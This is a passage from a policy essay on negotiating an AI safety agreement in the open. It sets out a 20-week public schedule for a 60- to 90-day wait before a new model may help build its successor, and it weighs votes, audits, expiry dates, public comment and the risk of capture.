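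General guidance would help too. According to a submission on the Mercatus Center's website, American authorities asked in February 2026 for comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, to replace guidelines from 2000 that they had withdrawn. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, proposes that Congress create safe harbours for safety work, or copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Having an official in the room should at least make the accusation of a cartel easier to check, but this evidence concerns legality and doesn't show that an official's presence makes the public more trusting.

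### When legislators vote

A vote gives elected representatives the power to demand changes, which can save an agreement as well as defeat it. The United States, Mexico and Canada signed their replacement for NAFTA in November 2018. Democrats, who had just won the House of Representatives, would not hold a vote until the three governments strengthened the agreement's labour rules and removed a clause that protected some expensive drugs from competition. The governments amended the text in December 2019. The House then approved it by 385 to 41, and the Senate by 89 to 10. Requiring a vote delayed the agreement by about a year and led to a text that many American unions supported.

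Legislators can also vote before the talks begin. Since the 1970s, Danish ministers have needed the backing of a parliamentary committee before taking a position on important European decisions. A negotiator with such a mandate is less likely to sign something that parliament later rejects, though the other side may learn the mandate's limits.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that Congress cannot anticipate all the choices involved in the government's own use of AI, much less write rules for them. An AI agreement could allow for the same limit by putting the main obligations in a text that needs a vote and letting a regulator update the technical details after public comment.

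How the vote is held also matters. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that American senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which covers hundreds of other subjects and almost always passes. An exemption approved that way would have a formal vote behind it but little of the legitimacy that a separate debate can provide.

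### Audit summaries and expiry dates

Once an agreement is in force, outsiders need a way to tell whether the parties are keeping it. An audit summary could list what the auditor was allowed to examine, which obligations the company met, how many serious problems remain and who paid for the audit. It would leave out the technical details.

Publication alone may achieve little. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless somebody also sets measurement standards, tells the relevant outsiders about failed checks and makes companies fix the problems (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The American board that inspects accounting firms pushes them to fix problems by keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishing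 them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. The same rule would give an AI company a reason to fix a fault promptly, without immediately revealing it to attackers.

The evidence on whether published inspections change behaviour is mixed. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurant windows in 1998. An early study found that fewer people then went to hospital with food poisoning, but a 2019 reanalysis found no convincing effect. AI audits are much harder for customers to understand than a letter grade, so journalists and insurers would probably be the main readers.

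An expiry date means the parties must defend an agreement again after they have seen how it works. This suits AI because a 60-day wait might be too short or pointless two years later. It can also make people more willing to accept a hurried text, since they can change it later. But useful rules can expire through neglect. The American antitrust exemption for sharing cyber-threat information lapsed in October 2025 when Congress failed to renew it, and Congress then restored it for only a few months. A review date avoids that danger because the agreement continues unless somebody acts. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have reviewed it every few years since 1975, often without agreeing on any changes.

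### A schedule for a 60- to 90-day wait

Suppose two democratic governments and three companies want to negotiate the waiting period Amodei has proposed before a much stronger new model can help build the next one. The governments will write the waiting period into their own laws, so the companies don't have to promise it to each other. All five agree to keep their conversations private and publish texts on fixed dates.

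| Week | Published | Withheld | Who comments | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft mandate, participants, rules on secrecy | Fallback positions | – | Both governments |
| 2–3 | Comments on the mandate | Commenters' private details | Anyone | – |
| 4 | Final mandate, reasons for refusals | Fallback positions | – | A committee of each legislature |
| 5–7 | Agendas, attendance, competition observers' notes | Conversations, model data, release plans | – | – |
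| 8–10 | First consolidated draft | Who proposed which wording, inspection methods | Anyone, plus a citizens' assembly on three weekends | – |
| 11–13 | Assembly's report, replies to comments, observers' notes | Conversations, model data, release plans | – | – |
| 14–15 | Second consolidated draft, reasons for refusals | Secret annex on inspections | Anyone on changed clauses, cleared experts on the annex | – |
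| 16 | Agenda, attendance, observers' notes | Conversations | – | Negotiators settle the text |
| 17–20 | Final text, experts' opinion of the annex | Secret annex | Witnesses at public hearings | Both legislatures, in week 20 |

The mandate is the place to debate whether to require a fixed wait. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an alternative that rewards companies for lowering their assessed risk, for example by using safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. This would be more flexible than a fixed wait, but it depends on subjective judgements that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse. A commenter who prefers the alternative should say so in week 2, because by week 8 the negotiators will have spent a month on the details of a fixed wait.

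The first consolidated draft might contain this clause:

A developer may not use a covered model to help build its successor until [60] [90] days after [training ends] [evaluators receive the model].

The second pair of brackets, on when the wait starts, could matter more than the dispute over 60 or 90 days, which most people would notice. Suppose a company normally tests a new model for 50 days after training, and only then gives it to outside evaluators and lets its own researchers use it. A 60-day wait would delay the researchers by 10 days if it starts when training ends, but by 60 days if it starts when the evaluators receive the model. A small developer or a university researcher with the draft could point this out in week 8, but someone who had read only a press release about a "60-day wait" could not tell which start date applied.

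The companies will also want to know that their rivals are really waiting. An article on Lawfare reports that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The public text should therefore give inspectors the right to examine each company's computing records, while the annex should set out how inspectors would detect a model that was secretly helping its successor. Each company would give its release plans to officials separately, so that no rival saw them.

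After the vote, the governments would publish audit summaries every six months. The law would come up for review after one year and expire after two unless both legislatures renewed it.

### Would this be too slow?

Comments and votes take 12 of the 20 weeks. Closed talks without a vote could finish in the other eight, so openness adds about 84 days, roughly the length of the wait. Technical staff can keep working while other people comment, so some of this time isn't wasted. But if a company were about to train a dangerous model in week 3, the schedule would be too slow.

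The governments could act first and consult afterwards. If their laws allowed it, they could impose an emergency rule in week 1 that requires a 90-day wait and expires in week 26. Choosing the longer wait would give companies a reason to finish the talks instead of dragging them out, and the expiry date would stop the rule from becoming permanent without a vote.

Openness also gets blamed for delays with other causes. Sandeep Vaheesan and Brian Callaci of the Open Markets Institute argue that critics wrongly blame democratic procedures when governments fail to get things done. Their argument is about American government in general and doesn't show that consultation is quick. But the openly drafted EU code took less than a year, while the secret investment talks lasted more than three years.

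### Capture, private channels and vetoes

Organised groups have the time to answer consultations, and most people don't. The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that American agencies tended to change proposed rules in the direction business commenters wanted. Large numbers of comments can also mislead. American regulators received about 22 million comments on internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make convincing fakes much cheaper to produce.

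Negotiators should treat public comments as a source of arguments, not as a vote. One good point about when a deadline starts to run is more useful than a million copies of the same letter. Citizens' assemblies are better for finding out what a cross-section of the public would accept. Requiring commenters to disclose who pays them also helps, though a determined company can still work through a friendly charity.

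The bargaining may also move to informal channels. Commission officials switched from emails to phone calls during TTIP, and executives expecting an observer at their meeting can settle matters over dinner the night before. The schedule reduces the temptation by leaving official conversations private, and companies would take a legal risk by making side deals, but some private messages would still go undetected. If a leak revealed that the real bargaining had happened informally, the published drafts would look staged and could make the backlash worse.

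The legislative vote is the hardest part to defend if the aim is for the agreement to survive. Of the ten agreements compared earlier, the three that collapsed all still needed some form of approval, so adding two votes gives opponents two more chances to block the agreement. Holding committee votes in week 4 moves some of that risk earlier, when a failure would lose a month rather than a signed agreement, but doesn't remove it. Skipping the votes would avoid a public defeat, but the rule would then bind nobody, and any signatory could walk away. Because a company profits from breaking the 60-day wait, I expect cheating or withdrawal to be a larger danger than losing a vote.

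### Consultation that cannot change the text

A consultation can do harm if the negotiators ignore it. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to submit the climate assembly's proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. He then rejected three of its 149 proposals, and the government weakened many others. When the members met in early 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Taking part had made the 150 members well informed, so they could tell journalists exactly what the government had dropped.

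People answer a consultation because they think it might make a difference. If nothing changes and nobody explains why, they have a reason to distrust the negotiators that people who didn't take part lack. They also have dated copies of their objections, which a campaign can use. The American invitations to comment on ACTA had this weakness, since people who had not seen the text could not tell whether their comments had affected it.

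Laboratory evidence partly contradicts this. In an experiment published in 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a target. Students who could give their opinion before the target was final thought the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only after the decision, when they could not change it, still thought it fairer than those who could not speak at all, perhaps because people like being heard for its own sake.

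The results may differ because the experimenters did not pretend the target was still open, whereas Macron had promised influence. If so, negotiators can consult on a nearly finished text without doing much damage, as long as they say which clauses are fixed. The schedule's week 14 notice should say that the 60- to 90-day range is settled and that only the changed clauses are open to comment.
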